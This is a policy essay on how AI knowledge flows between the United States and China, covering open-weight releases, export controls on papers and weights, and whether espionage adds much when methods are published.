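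Muon, a method for correcting weights during training, is an American idea that was developed further in China. The usual method, AdamW, adjusts the size of each correction separately for every weight. Muon treats the corrections to a whole matrix together and evens out their strength in different directions, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described it in a blog post in December 2024. Two months later Moonshot published changes that made it work for large language models, and reported that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 that summer, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in 2026. PyTorch now includes Muon with an optional setting taken from Moonshot's version, so American developers can use the Chinese improvement in their ordinary software.

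Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that Chinese chip companies can tune their products for a model directly once its weights are public. This makes it easier to move away from Nvidia's software, although the article cites an estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes this as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Luong argues that openness helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. That is plausible, because a company with few chips gains a lot from experiments that a competitor has already run. Openness also gives each company less time to profit from its own discoveries.

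Jin and colleagues tried to show that American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They looked at four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024, most of them new export controls. They counted forks, the copies of a project that developers make on GitHub to work on it. Around these dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers they labelled Chinese and by 0.012 among those they labelled American.

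The study labeled forks as Chinese or American by the time of day, which is a serious weakness. It counted everything before 18:00 as Chinese and everything later as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, in which 18:00 is early afternoon in New York, so the "Chinese" group probably includes Europe's working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release would have increased forks even without new restrictions. The study also treats a growing number of papers on saving computation as a sign of a Chinese reaction. But the formula in its methods subtracts the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, and that difference can grow simply because China publishes more papers on everything. The restrictions may well have had the effect that Jin and colleagues describe, but their data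 do not establish it.

The technical reports are better evidence that Chinese laboratories now learn a great deal from one another. It was fair to call American openness China's main source of AI knowledge from 2017 to 2024, but by 2026 this was no longer true of new knowledge. American laboratories publish less about their best models, and a Chinese engineer who wants to build a mixture-of-experts model or train a reasoning model can learn more from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba than from American ones.

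Older American contributions are still in use. Chinese models contain SwiGLU, most Chinese developers train with PyTorch, and Llama supplies far more of the code in Hugging Face's library than any Chinese model does. American companies also continue to influence Chinese ones without publishing their methods. They show what is possible, as OpenAI did with o1, and Chinese companies learn from the answers they collect from American services.

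### Possible limits on Chinese releases

Either government could restrict the flow out of China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration showed signs that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence.

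Beijing was considering limits of its own. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, described meetings about restrictions between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The restrictions could cover both open and closed models, though perhaps only future ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

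President Xi Jinping called for open-source development in a speech on 17 July, and some observers concluded that this settled whether China would crack down on open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed, because Xi also called for security and control in that speech. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He sees clear benefits for China in open release, including goodwill abroad and pressure on American companies' prices. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve all their users and train new models at the same time.

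Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking is a more likely reason. Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who similarly said China might find models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

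On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, a draft that proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies. It exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not cover the methods and weights that Chinese companies have already published. According to Xinhua, companies that want to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but selling foreigners access through a website or app would not.

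AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies had to register certain transfers immediately, while consultation on the final rules ran until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cited an account linked to state television. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the same account said AI companies could keep selling their products as usual.

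The draft therefore favours open release, but it gives officials advance notice and a procedure that they could tighten later. It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. A strong programming model can write such code even if its developer did not intend it to, so the ban could cover such models if officials read it broadly.

A strict limit on publication would harm China's own laboratories. Moonshot was able to build on DeepSeek-V3, and Z.ai on DeepSeek's sparse attention, because DeepSeek had published both openly. Beijing could ask companies to share weights only within China, but a file that hundreds of Chinese companies can download is unlikely to stay in the country for long.

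## American rules on publishing research and releasing weights

China's draft controls exempt material that is already public. American export law has a similar exemption, which is why Google could publish the transformer and Meta could release Llama without asking the government first.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations require licences for sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, excludes unclassified technology or software once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". They can do this by posting it on a public website, presenting it at an open conference, putting it in a public library, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor,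 as long as they intend it to become public if the journal accepts it.

The exemption has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make the frame of a gun. The department has thus restricted public material before, and could try to add an exception for weights.

Llama fits the wording less neatly than a research paper does, because a strict lawyer might read the conditions in Meta's licence as restrictions on dissemination. This mattered little in practice in 2023, because the government had no export control aimed at model weights.

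### The Corson report

American officials argued over open science long before language models existed. In March 1982, a speaker whom the National Academies later quoted told former intelligence officers that Soviet spies exploited America's "soft underbelly", including its open press and universities. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired a study of the problem sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation.

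Corson's panel reported that autumn, in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the panel secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances met intelligence officials twice more. Those six reported in Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, that none of the militarily important losses that officials had traced came through universities or free scientific exchange. The known abuses by visiting Soviet scientists were mostly minor, such as studying subjects outside the agreed programme or spending suspiciously long in the library. The six remarked that most American researchers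 would look suspicious on their own campuses by this standard.

The most concrete figure came from intelligence officials, who said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology acquired from the West. This figure does not separate open sources from covert ones, because the services also collected material openly and publications supplied part of the remaining 30%. Deutch and colleagues estimated that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sorted and circulated unclassified foreign documents, though they doubted that this sped up technology transfer much. The "very small percentage" that officials quoted referred only to direct exchanges between scientists and students.

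The National Academies panel acknowledged gaps in the evidence. The government's committee on technology transfer had begun examining the problem only in late 1981 and had not sorted its cases by source. Measuring the damage from one channel would have required tracing many pieces of information from the United States to a Soviet laboratory and then into a weapon, which nobody had done. Ideas from journals are also harder to trace than stolen equipment.

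The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
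4. The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

Research on language models easily meets the first condition and arguably the next two. Much of it now fails the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish strong models and methods of their own. A new American method could still meet all four, at least until someone else discovered it. Even then, the panel would have allowed only mild restrictions on unclassified work, such as giving the government 60 days to request changes to a manuscript but not require them.

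The panel's best-known finding does not apply to AI, where open channels seem to have supplied most of what Chinese developers learned from abroad. Its other arguments hold up better. It thought secrecy would slow American research and that information available throughout the United States would reach other countries anyway. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". The panel worried most about the know-how that papers do not convey and that visitors gain by working in a laboratory for a long time.

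President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, cites the panel's finding that open communication of basic research was a minor contributor. Its central policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, ideally before it awards the grant.

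NSDD-189 covers federally funded research that scientists at universities and laboratories would ordinarily publish. It distinguishes this research from companies' proprietary research and product development, so it protects an academic with a federal grant but not Meta, which relied on the exemption for published material when it released Llama.

### From papers to weights

The Commerce Department first considered open weights in detail in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting the release of powerful models, monitoring them, and promoting openness. It advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" but to keep the option to do so later. Officials would track indicators, including the gap in ability between open and closed models, and act if the risks passed a set threshold. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to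 White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that measuring the added risks and benefits was "extremely difficult".

Six months later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export control on model weights. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to China, and BIS would normally have refused. The rule exempted published weights.

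It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. If *C* is the computation used to train a closed model and *C*<sub>pub</sub> the computation used to train that published model, the control applied only when

*C* ≥ max(10<sup>26</sup>, *C*<sub>pub</sub>).

One very large open release, from any country, would therefore have exempted every smaller closed model from the control. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only what competitors cannot already download. But computation is a rough measure of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with about a tenth of the threshold amount of computation, yet the government's testers judged it about as capable as GPT-5. Under the 2025 rule, an American company could have sent a similar closed model to China without a licence for its weights.

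The rule also would have required a company to get a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in Shanghai, but not to post them publicly.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it. The stated objections concerned burdens on American companies and relations with the dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier, not weights. About a year later, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS had still not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

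In June 2026 the government restricted access to Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, called this novel because Commerce was treating access to a model as an export, even though the weights stayed where they were. A foreign customer who only typed questions into a model could now count as receiving an export, while anyone could still download published weights.

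The White House also left open models out of the voluntary review framework it completed in August for the most advanced models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that officials wanted more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. It also noted that users can remove an open model's safeguards, which would make a review fairly ineffective. That is true of a review of safeguards, but testing a model's capabilities would matter more for an open model than a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model after release.

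*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they might later extend the framework to open models. In November, Meyers and two co-authors were still asking, in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. By early December, the United States appeared to have no rule requiring permission to publish weights.

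### The NeurIPS ban

A short-lived mistake by the organisers of NeurIPS showed that restrictions can disrupt research even when the law does not require them. On 23 March 2026 they published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a Treasury search tool covering far more organisations than the conference had to exclude. The Wire China reported that the database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously barred only those on one Treasury list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

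The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026), issued on 27 March, said the association would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would move the money to other conferences. It would also no longer count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its funding. The China Computer Federation joined the call for a boycott. Some researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers.

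The organisers reversed the rule later that day, four days after publishing it. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised. The Chinese association did not change its position. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared taking part would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. These reports describe what people intended, so they do not show how many papers the conference lost.

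If the ban had lasted, it would have kept very little knowledge from China. Engineers at Megvii could still have read every paper online, but they would have lost expert reviews and conversations with other researchers. Foreign researchers would have lost the chance to question them about their work. Americans had a lot to lose, since Tsinghua University had overtaken Google the year before as the conference's largest contributor.

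Joint American and Chinese work on AI had already been declining since its peak in 2019, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications. Researchers also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that mostly ended up targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at a leading American public university said he could now hardly find an applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. If such students stay home, China keeps researchers who might otherwise have worked in the United States.

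### Whether to restrict

The case for restricting weights is much stronger than the case for restricting papers, because a weight file is ready to use, like the gun files that Commerce already controls. When BIS defended its 2025 rule, it warned that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems and carry out mass surveillance.

Opponents reply that withholding American weights would achieve little because China has strong models of its own. This is convincing for a model like Llama 13B, which the makers of ChatBIT could soon have replaced with a Chinese one, but much less so for a model well ahead of anything Chinese companies have released. The best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in the joint British and American hacking test, and publishing the weights of one would give hackers everywhere, including in China, something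 they cannot now download.

American companies already keep those models closed, so a rule limited to them would change little today. It would mainly guard against a company deciding to release one later. Officials would still have to decide which models were dangerous enough to restrict, and they would need to test the models directly, because the computation threshold in the 2025 rule would have missed some capable ones.

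Restricting papers would do more harm for less benefit. The leading companies already withhold their most valuable methods, so a government review would mainly affect universities and smaller laboratories. A six-month delay in publishing a method might slow a Chinese competitor, but it would also slow American start-ups that could have used it. The review also would not cover papers that Chinese laboratories publish.

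Supporters of open release also argue that the United States gains influence when other people build on its models. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August arguing that leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem" rather than on one frontier model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the cloud computing that many companies use to run them. But developers have moved to Chinese models as Meta has retreated from open release, so the concern about losing influence is real. It is a reason to release good models, though not necessarily the best ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

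### Whether a ban could work

Once weights are public, nobody can reliably remove them. Even a very large model is easy to copy. At one byte for each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the model in

(2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8) / 10<sup>9</sup> = 22,400 seconds,

or just over six hours. Users could then fine-tune the model and share it under another name. Fingerprinting might reveal where it came from, but only if investigators could get hold of a copy or test it.

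Washington could still make a banned model much less useful to business by ordering Hugging Face and American cloud companies to stop hosting it. Large companies with lawyers and auditors would probably stop using it. Such a ban could work reasonably well to stop American companies from using Chinese models, but it would not take a released American model away from a Chinese laboratory or the PLA.

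A ban on releasing new weights would be easier to enforce, because few American companies can train a leading model and the government knows who they are. But it would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. Proposed penalties for distillation would not help either, since they concern how companies obtain answers from closed models.

A ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Corson's panel warned that the Constitution limits the government's power to restrain scientific communication. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could answer that people cannot read billions of weights as they read a program, and that it wants to control what the file does rather than the ideas in it. Courts have not settled whether these distinctions matter.

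## Whether legal diffusion makes theft redundant

Chinese developers can read nearly every published paper and download every open model, and American law does not stop them. Some people conclude that stealing from American laboratories would gain them very little. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. The ideas needed to build a strong language model are public.
2. When a laboratory keeps a method secret, others soon rediscover it or someone publishes it.
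3. Chinese developers are mainly short of chips and skilled people, and stolen files supply neither.

Few people defend all three together, though Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, comes close. In an interview that MR Online published in English, he said that "closed-source moats are fleeting" and that keeping OpenAI's models closed could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's growing know-how. But he was explaining why DeepSeek publishes its methods, and he did not discuss espionage.

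Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 Meta essay, that "innovations are quickly copied and absorbed within months". He also credited chip export controls with slowing foreign labs. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a forum post about AI predictions, suggested that China might not bother to hack American labs because distillation is cheaper and easier.

Since even a few secrets can hold a developer back, the argument depends mostly on how fast secrets spread and how much a thief can do without more chips and better engineers. A shortage of chips would make theft useless rather than redundant. But a company that gets more chips later could use files it stole earlier, if they were still current.

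### How much time theft gains

Start the clock when an American laboratory gets a new method to work. Let *P* be the number of months until a Chinese developer could be using a published version, and *R* the number until it would have worked out its own. Let *S* be the number until it could have a stolen version working, including the time needed to understand and adapt the files. The theft then gains

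*G* = max(0, min(*P*, *R*) − *S*)

months. The figures here are illustrative:

| | Published version | Own version | Stolen version | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method that someone soon publishes | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| A method that stays secret | Never | 18 months | 4 months | 14 months |

If the developer took seven months to understand the stolen files, it would gain nothing by stealing a method that was soon to be published, because its own researchers would have worked out the method by then.

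A developer also can't use a method until it has enough chips to apply it. If the chips arrive after 10 months, stealing the soon-published method gains nothing, because the developer has to wait for the chips either way. Stealing the other method still gains 8 months, because the developer could use it from month 10 instead of month 18.

However, some methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If a stolen method cuts the computation for a training run to a third, a run that would have taken nine months on the available chips takes three. A chip shortage makes that kind of secret more valuable, which is a serious problem for the argument that theft is redundant.

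*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separated the effects of more computation, methods that everyone shares, and methods particular to one developer. Developers' own methods did little to advance the best models, but they contributed about as much as shared methods to the efficiency of smaller, cheaper models. A company with plenty of chips may therefore have little need of its competitors' secrets, while a company short of chips could gain a lot from them. Some of each developer's advantage may come from its staff's skill, though, which a thief can't copy from a file.

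Nobody knows in advance how long each route will take. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the routes as a race between a rival's own research, theft, leaks, distillation and foreign releases. Whichever finishes first decides the date. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, the average wait is

1 / (λ<sub>other</sub> + λ<sub>theft</sub>),

where each λ is the number of successes expected per year. Suppose all the other routes together have a rate of 2 per year, so the average wait is 6 months. Adding theft at a rate of 1 per year shortens it to 4 months. If the other routes have a rate of only 0.5 per year, the same theft shortens the wait from 24 months to 8. Theft therefore gains most where everything else is slow, even if it is no more likely to succeed there.

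RAND warns that stolen methods could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries", and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". These warnings are hard to reconcile with the lag of four to eight months between the best American models and their competitors. If a Chinese developer would match a released model in six months anyway, stealing everything behind it would provide that capability at most six months sooner. A gain of years would be possible if earlier thefts were already keeping the lag short, if laboratories had unreleased models far ahead of their public ones, or if the stolen model could itself speed up research.

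The lag could also grow as laboratories publish less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secret innovations could slow followers considerably, but argues that followers still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. The value of a theft depends on how long catching up takes.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought theft would matter enormously. In June 2024, in the essay series Situational Awareness, he predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence to China within 12 to 24 months. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

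He accepted that secrets had mattered less while laboratories published most of their methods. But the laboratories had stopped doing so, and he expected that within a few years their unpublished methods would matter more than having a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times as large. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026, and no public evidence shows that China stole a breakthrough of the kind he warned about in that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Aschenbrenner was especially worried about the theft of whatever method would succeed training on ever more web text, and he named reinforcement learning as a candidate. Chinese laboratories had a strong reinforcement learning method within eight months of his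 essay, but DeepSeek most likely developed R1's training method independently.

The forecast is hard to refute, because he also expected China to stay competitive if the secrets leaked, and it has stayed competitive. Another commenter on *How did Leopold do?* doubted that evidence of espionage would have come out by now. That doubt is fair, since the public learned only in 1995 that the physicist Ted Hall had given American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union half a century earlier.

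Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies do not have everything American AI companies have, although the investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Aschenbrenner, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, Chinese companies created tens of thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers, which a company with Claude's weights could generate on its own chips. Chinese intelligence services might hold the weights without sharing them, but then the theft would not have helped the companies build models.

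His comparison with larger clusters also looks too strong so far. He estimated that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. At that rate, an advantage of *m* months in methods is worth

10<sup>0.5*m*/12</sup>

times as many chips. Six months is worth a factor of 1.8, and a factor of 10 takes two years. A laboratory would therefore have to keep two years of progress entirely to itself to get the smaller of the two advantages he described. A single discovery could be worth more than this average suggests, especially if it gives models an ability that extra computation would not.

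*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with substantial help from AI, says Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect open models to fade and secret methods to give America a durable advantage. It concludes that locking down laboratories "buys time, not denial". A reader replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the advantage of closed ones. The post treats the time gained as a minor benefit, but if better security delays a rival, theft must be able to speed that rival up, so a finite delay does not show that theft is redundant.

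### Toner and the intelligence agencies

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation clearly helped Chinese companies but that several other factors, "both legitimate and illegitimate", were "at least as important". She called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as if their progress rested solely on theft.

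Five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their advisory that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' strategy and led to "significantly shorter AI development timelines". They may have had secret evidence, while Toner relied on public information. But they do not say in their summary how much time was saved, and saving six weeks would have very different consequences from saving two years.

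Toner's position is easier to defend, partly because she claims less. She leaves open how much of China's progress came from theft other than distillation. She gave examples of what thieves can reach. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

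Data can be secret too, as the Mercor breach shows. A developer that has read how to train on expert-written examples still has to pay experts to write them. Stolen examples would save that money and possibly months of work. But Toner does not say that data from the breach reached a Chinese developer.

### Would rivals steal closed models anyway?

In his July 2024 essay in favour of open-source AI, Zuckerberg made almost the reverse of the redundancy argument. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies were skilled, most technology companies had weak security, and a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. He said closed models would mainly keep the technology from start-ups, universities and small businesses.

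The redundancy argument assumes that theft adds little because a rival can get the same thing legally at about the same time. Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning in reverse, assuming that publication adds little because theft is so fast.

He was right about the size of the files, at least for his own models. The largest model Meta released that month has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Toner estimates that today's leading models take up several terabytes, which makes them harder, but not impossible, to smuggle out.

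His argument is weaker where it assumes that one stolen copy helps a rival country as much as a public release. A spy agency might give the copy to a single company or keep it for its own hackers, whereas a public release reaches every company, university and military institute at once. The makers of ChatBIT could use Llama because anyone could download it. If another part of the state had stolen the model instead, the two military research institutes involved might not have received it.

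Commey's model shows the limits of Zuckerberg's argument. Commey assumes that a sophisticated adversary would find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year, while ordinary defenders, such as the people who maintain software, would find one at 0.70. At a yearly rate of λ, the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. After one year, that is 39% for the adversary and 50% for the defenders. Releasing the model would help the defenders more often, but it would still help the adversary in 39% of cases. Commey also counts opportunistic criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model.

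Zuckerberg has since become more selective about open release, warning that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" (Fortune, 2025). In his August 2026 essay, he promised to resume releasing some open models but called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If a two-month lead is that valuable, a theft that gains only two months is still worth preventing.

### The Soviet bomb

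The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of espionage speeding up a programme that would have succeeded anyway. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that this bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. He judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, spying saved the Soviet Union two to three years.

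In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin questioned whether espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project any time. Soviet scientists could not be sure that the stolen material was genuine, so they checked and adapted it laboriously. He accepted that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, had separately supplied the bomb design, which made an American trick less likely.

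Holloway's estimate is a historian's judgement about what might have happened, but some saving seems likely because checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one. AI developers would have an easier time than Soviet scientists did, because they could try a stolen training method on a small model within days, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors to produce plutonium.

Stolen knowledge also helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had tried to buy up worldwide. The simplest kind of bomb needs a rare form of uranium that would have been slow and expensive to extract from the poor ore the Soviet Union had. Plutonium was easier to make from that ore, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. A Chinese laboratory that stole a more efficient training method could similarly get more from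 a limited supply of chips.

Two or three years were enough to matter politically. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to one in 1950, and some historians think the Soviet atomic bomb was part of the reason. By Holloway's dates, Stalin would not yet have had a bomb in 1950 without the spies.

The comparison with the Soviet bomb program is limited because the Soviet Union could not download an American bomb or learn from the bombs of several competing companies, whereas a Chinese developer can study dozens of models. China's lag in AI is also measured in months, so theft would save less time. Still, the Soviet case shows that a country can gain something important from theft even when it has excellent scientists and is on course to succeed.

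### Open knowledge can make theft more useful

Soviet engineers also had the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of how it had built the bomb, released in August 1945. They used it as a textbook and as a checklist of problems to solve. Spies supplied details the report left out, and Soviet physicists knew enough to understand them.

Open knowledge and theft may each make the other more useful. Researchers who have read the public literature and trained their own models know which secrets they need and how to apply them, whereas inexperienced ones might not recognise the important line in a stolen file.

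Open knowledge also helps a laboratory rediscover secrets without stealing them, which makes theft less valuable. In the time-gain model, it shortens both *R* and *S*, and the result depends on which falls further. These figures are illustrative too, and assume that nobody publishes the method:

| | Own version | Stolen version | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious method, inexperienced laboratory | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
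| Obvious method, experienced laboratory | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Surprising method, inexperienced laboratory | 36 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Surprising method, experienced laboratory | 30 months | 4 months | 26 months |

Experience makes theft less valuable when the method is one that any good team would soon try. It makes theft much more valuable when the method is hard to think of but easy to use once known. SwiGLU, the change to the feed-forward block that nobody can fully explain, is the kind of method that fits: a competent engineer could add it in an afternoon, but theory would not have led anyone to it. (Google published it, so nobody had to steal it.)

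Theft and open knowledge are therefore complements for some secrets but not for others. Their complementarity matters more now than in 2020, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have enough experience to use almost any method quickly. That experience would also let them rediscover many methods quickly.

China has long collected foreign knowledge both openly and secretly. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, gathers foreign journals, reports and conference papers and makes them available to Chinese researchers. In a 1991 manual on collecting information about defence technology, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao estimated that open sources could meet about 80% of the need and that the rest required secret methods. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, describes this system of open collection alongside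 recruitment abroad and theft.

Such a system can make espionage more efficient. Analysts who have read everything a foreign laboratory publishes can see what it has left out, who probably knows the missing information and which projects it has suddenly stopped publishing about. The system probably matters less for language models than it did for aircraft or missiles, because Chinese engineers can read new papers online the day they appear. No public study measures what the state's collectors have contributed to Chinese AI.

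American officials say the spying continues. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reported in November that US intelligence had warned of a broad Chinese effort to steal AI and chip technology, involving the government, private companies and ordinary citizens.

These efforts to steal secrets are only weak evidence that theft works, even though they would look like a waste of money if open collection made theft redundant. A spy agency can't know which secrets someone will publish next month, and it may keep trying because a few successes would justify many failures. It may also want secrets for reasons unrelated to training models, such as finding flaws in American software.

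### It depends on what someone steals

The redundancy argument is much stronger for some targets than for others.

| What someone steals | Legal alternative | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A method that is already public | Read the paper | Chips, data and engineers |
| An unpublished method | Rediscover it or wait for publication | Chips, data and engineers |
| The weights of an unreleased model | Build an equally good model | Enough chips to run it |
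| Hardware designs | Design similar hardware | Factories and suppliers |

A developer who steals a published method gains nothing except any extra details in the laboratory's own code. Most of what Chinese developers needed to know in 2023 had already been published.

Competitors can infer some unpublished methods from a finished product, but not others. Situational Awareness draws a comparison with trading firms, some of which keep their advantage for years even though an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour. Theft is most valuable when a secret is easy to steal but hard to rediscover.

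Open channels, however, offer no copy of an unreleased model's weights. Toner points out that a thief would get the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief would also need far fewer chips. A three-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 38 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, though running it well would take more. Training it would take thousands of chips for months.

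*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a column in The Cipher Brief, argues that Chinese developers could use stolen models to get round American chip controls. This is true when the model serves a small number of users, such as a team of military hackers. A company serving millions of customers would still need many chips. But it could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, with access to every output probability and no need for false accounts.

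The time a thief would gain by stealing a model depends on how soon Chinese developers could build one as good. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic had already restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models in the British and American hacking test. Someone who had stolen one of those models in April would therefore have gained more than three months, and would have had its hacking ability while many of the flaws it could find were still unfixed.

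Aschenbrenner himself thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe. He mainly feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use it to improve its own models. The gain would grow over time instead of ending when the thief's competitors released something similar. Laboratories use AI for a growing share of their research, so this possibility is less remote than in 2024.

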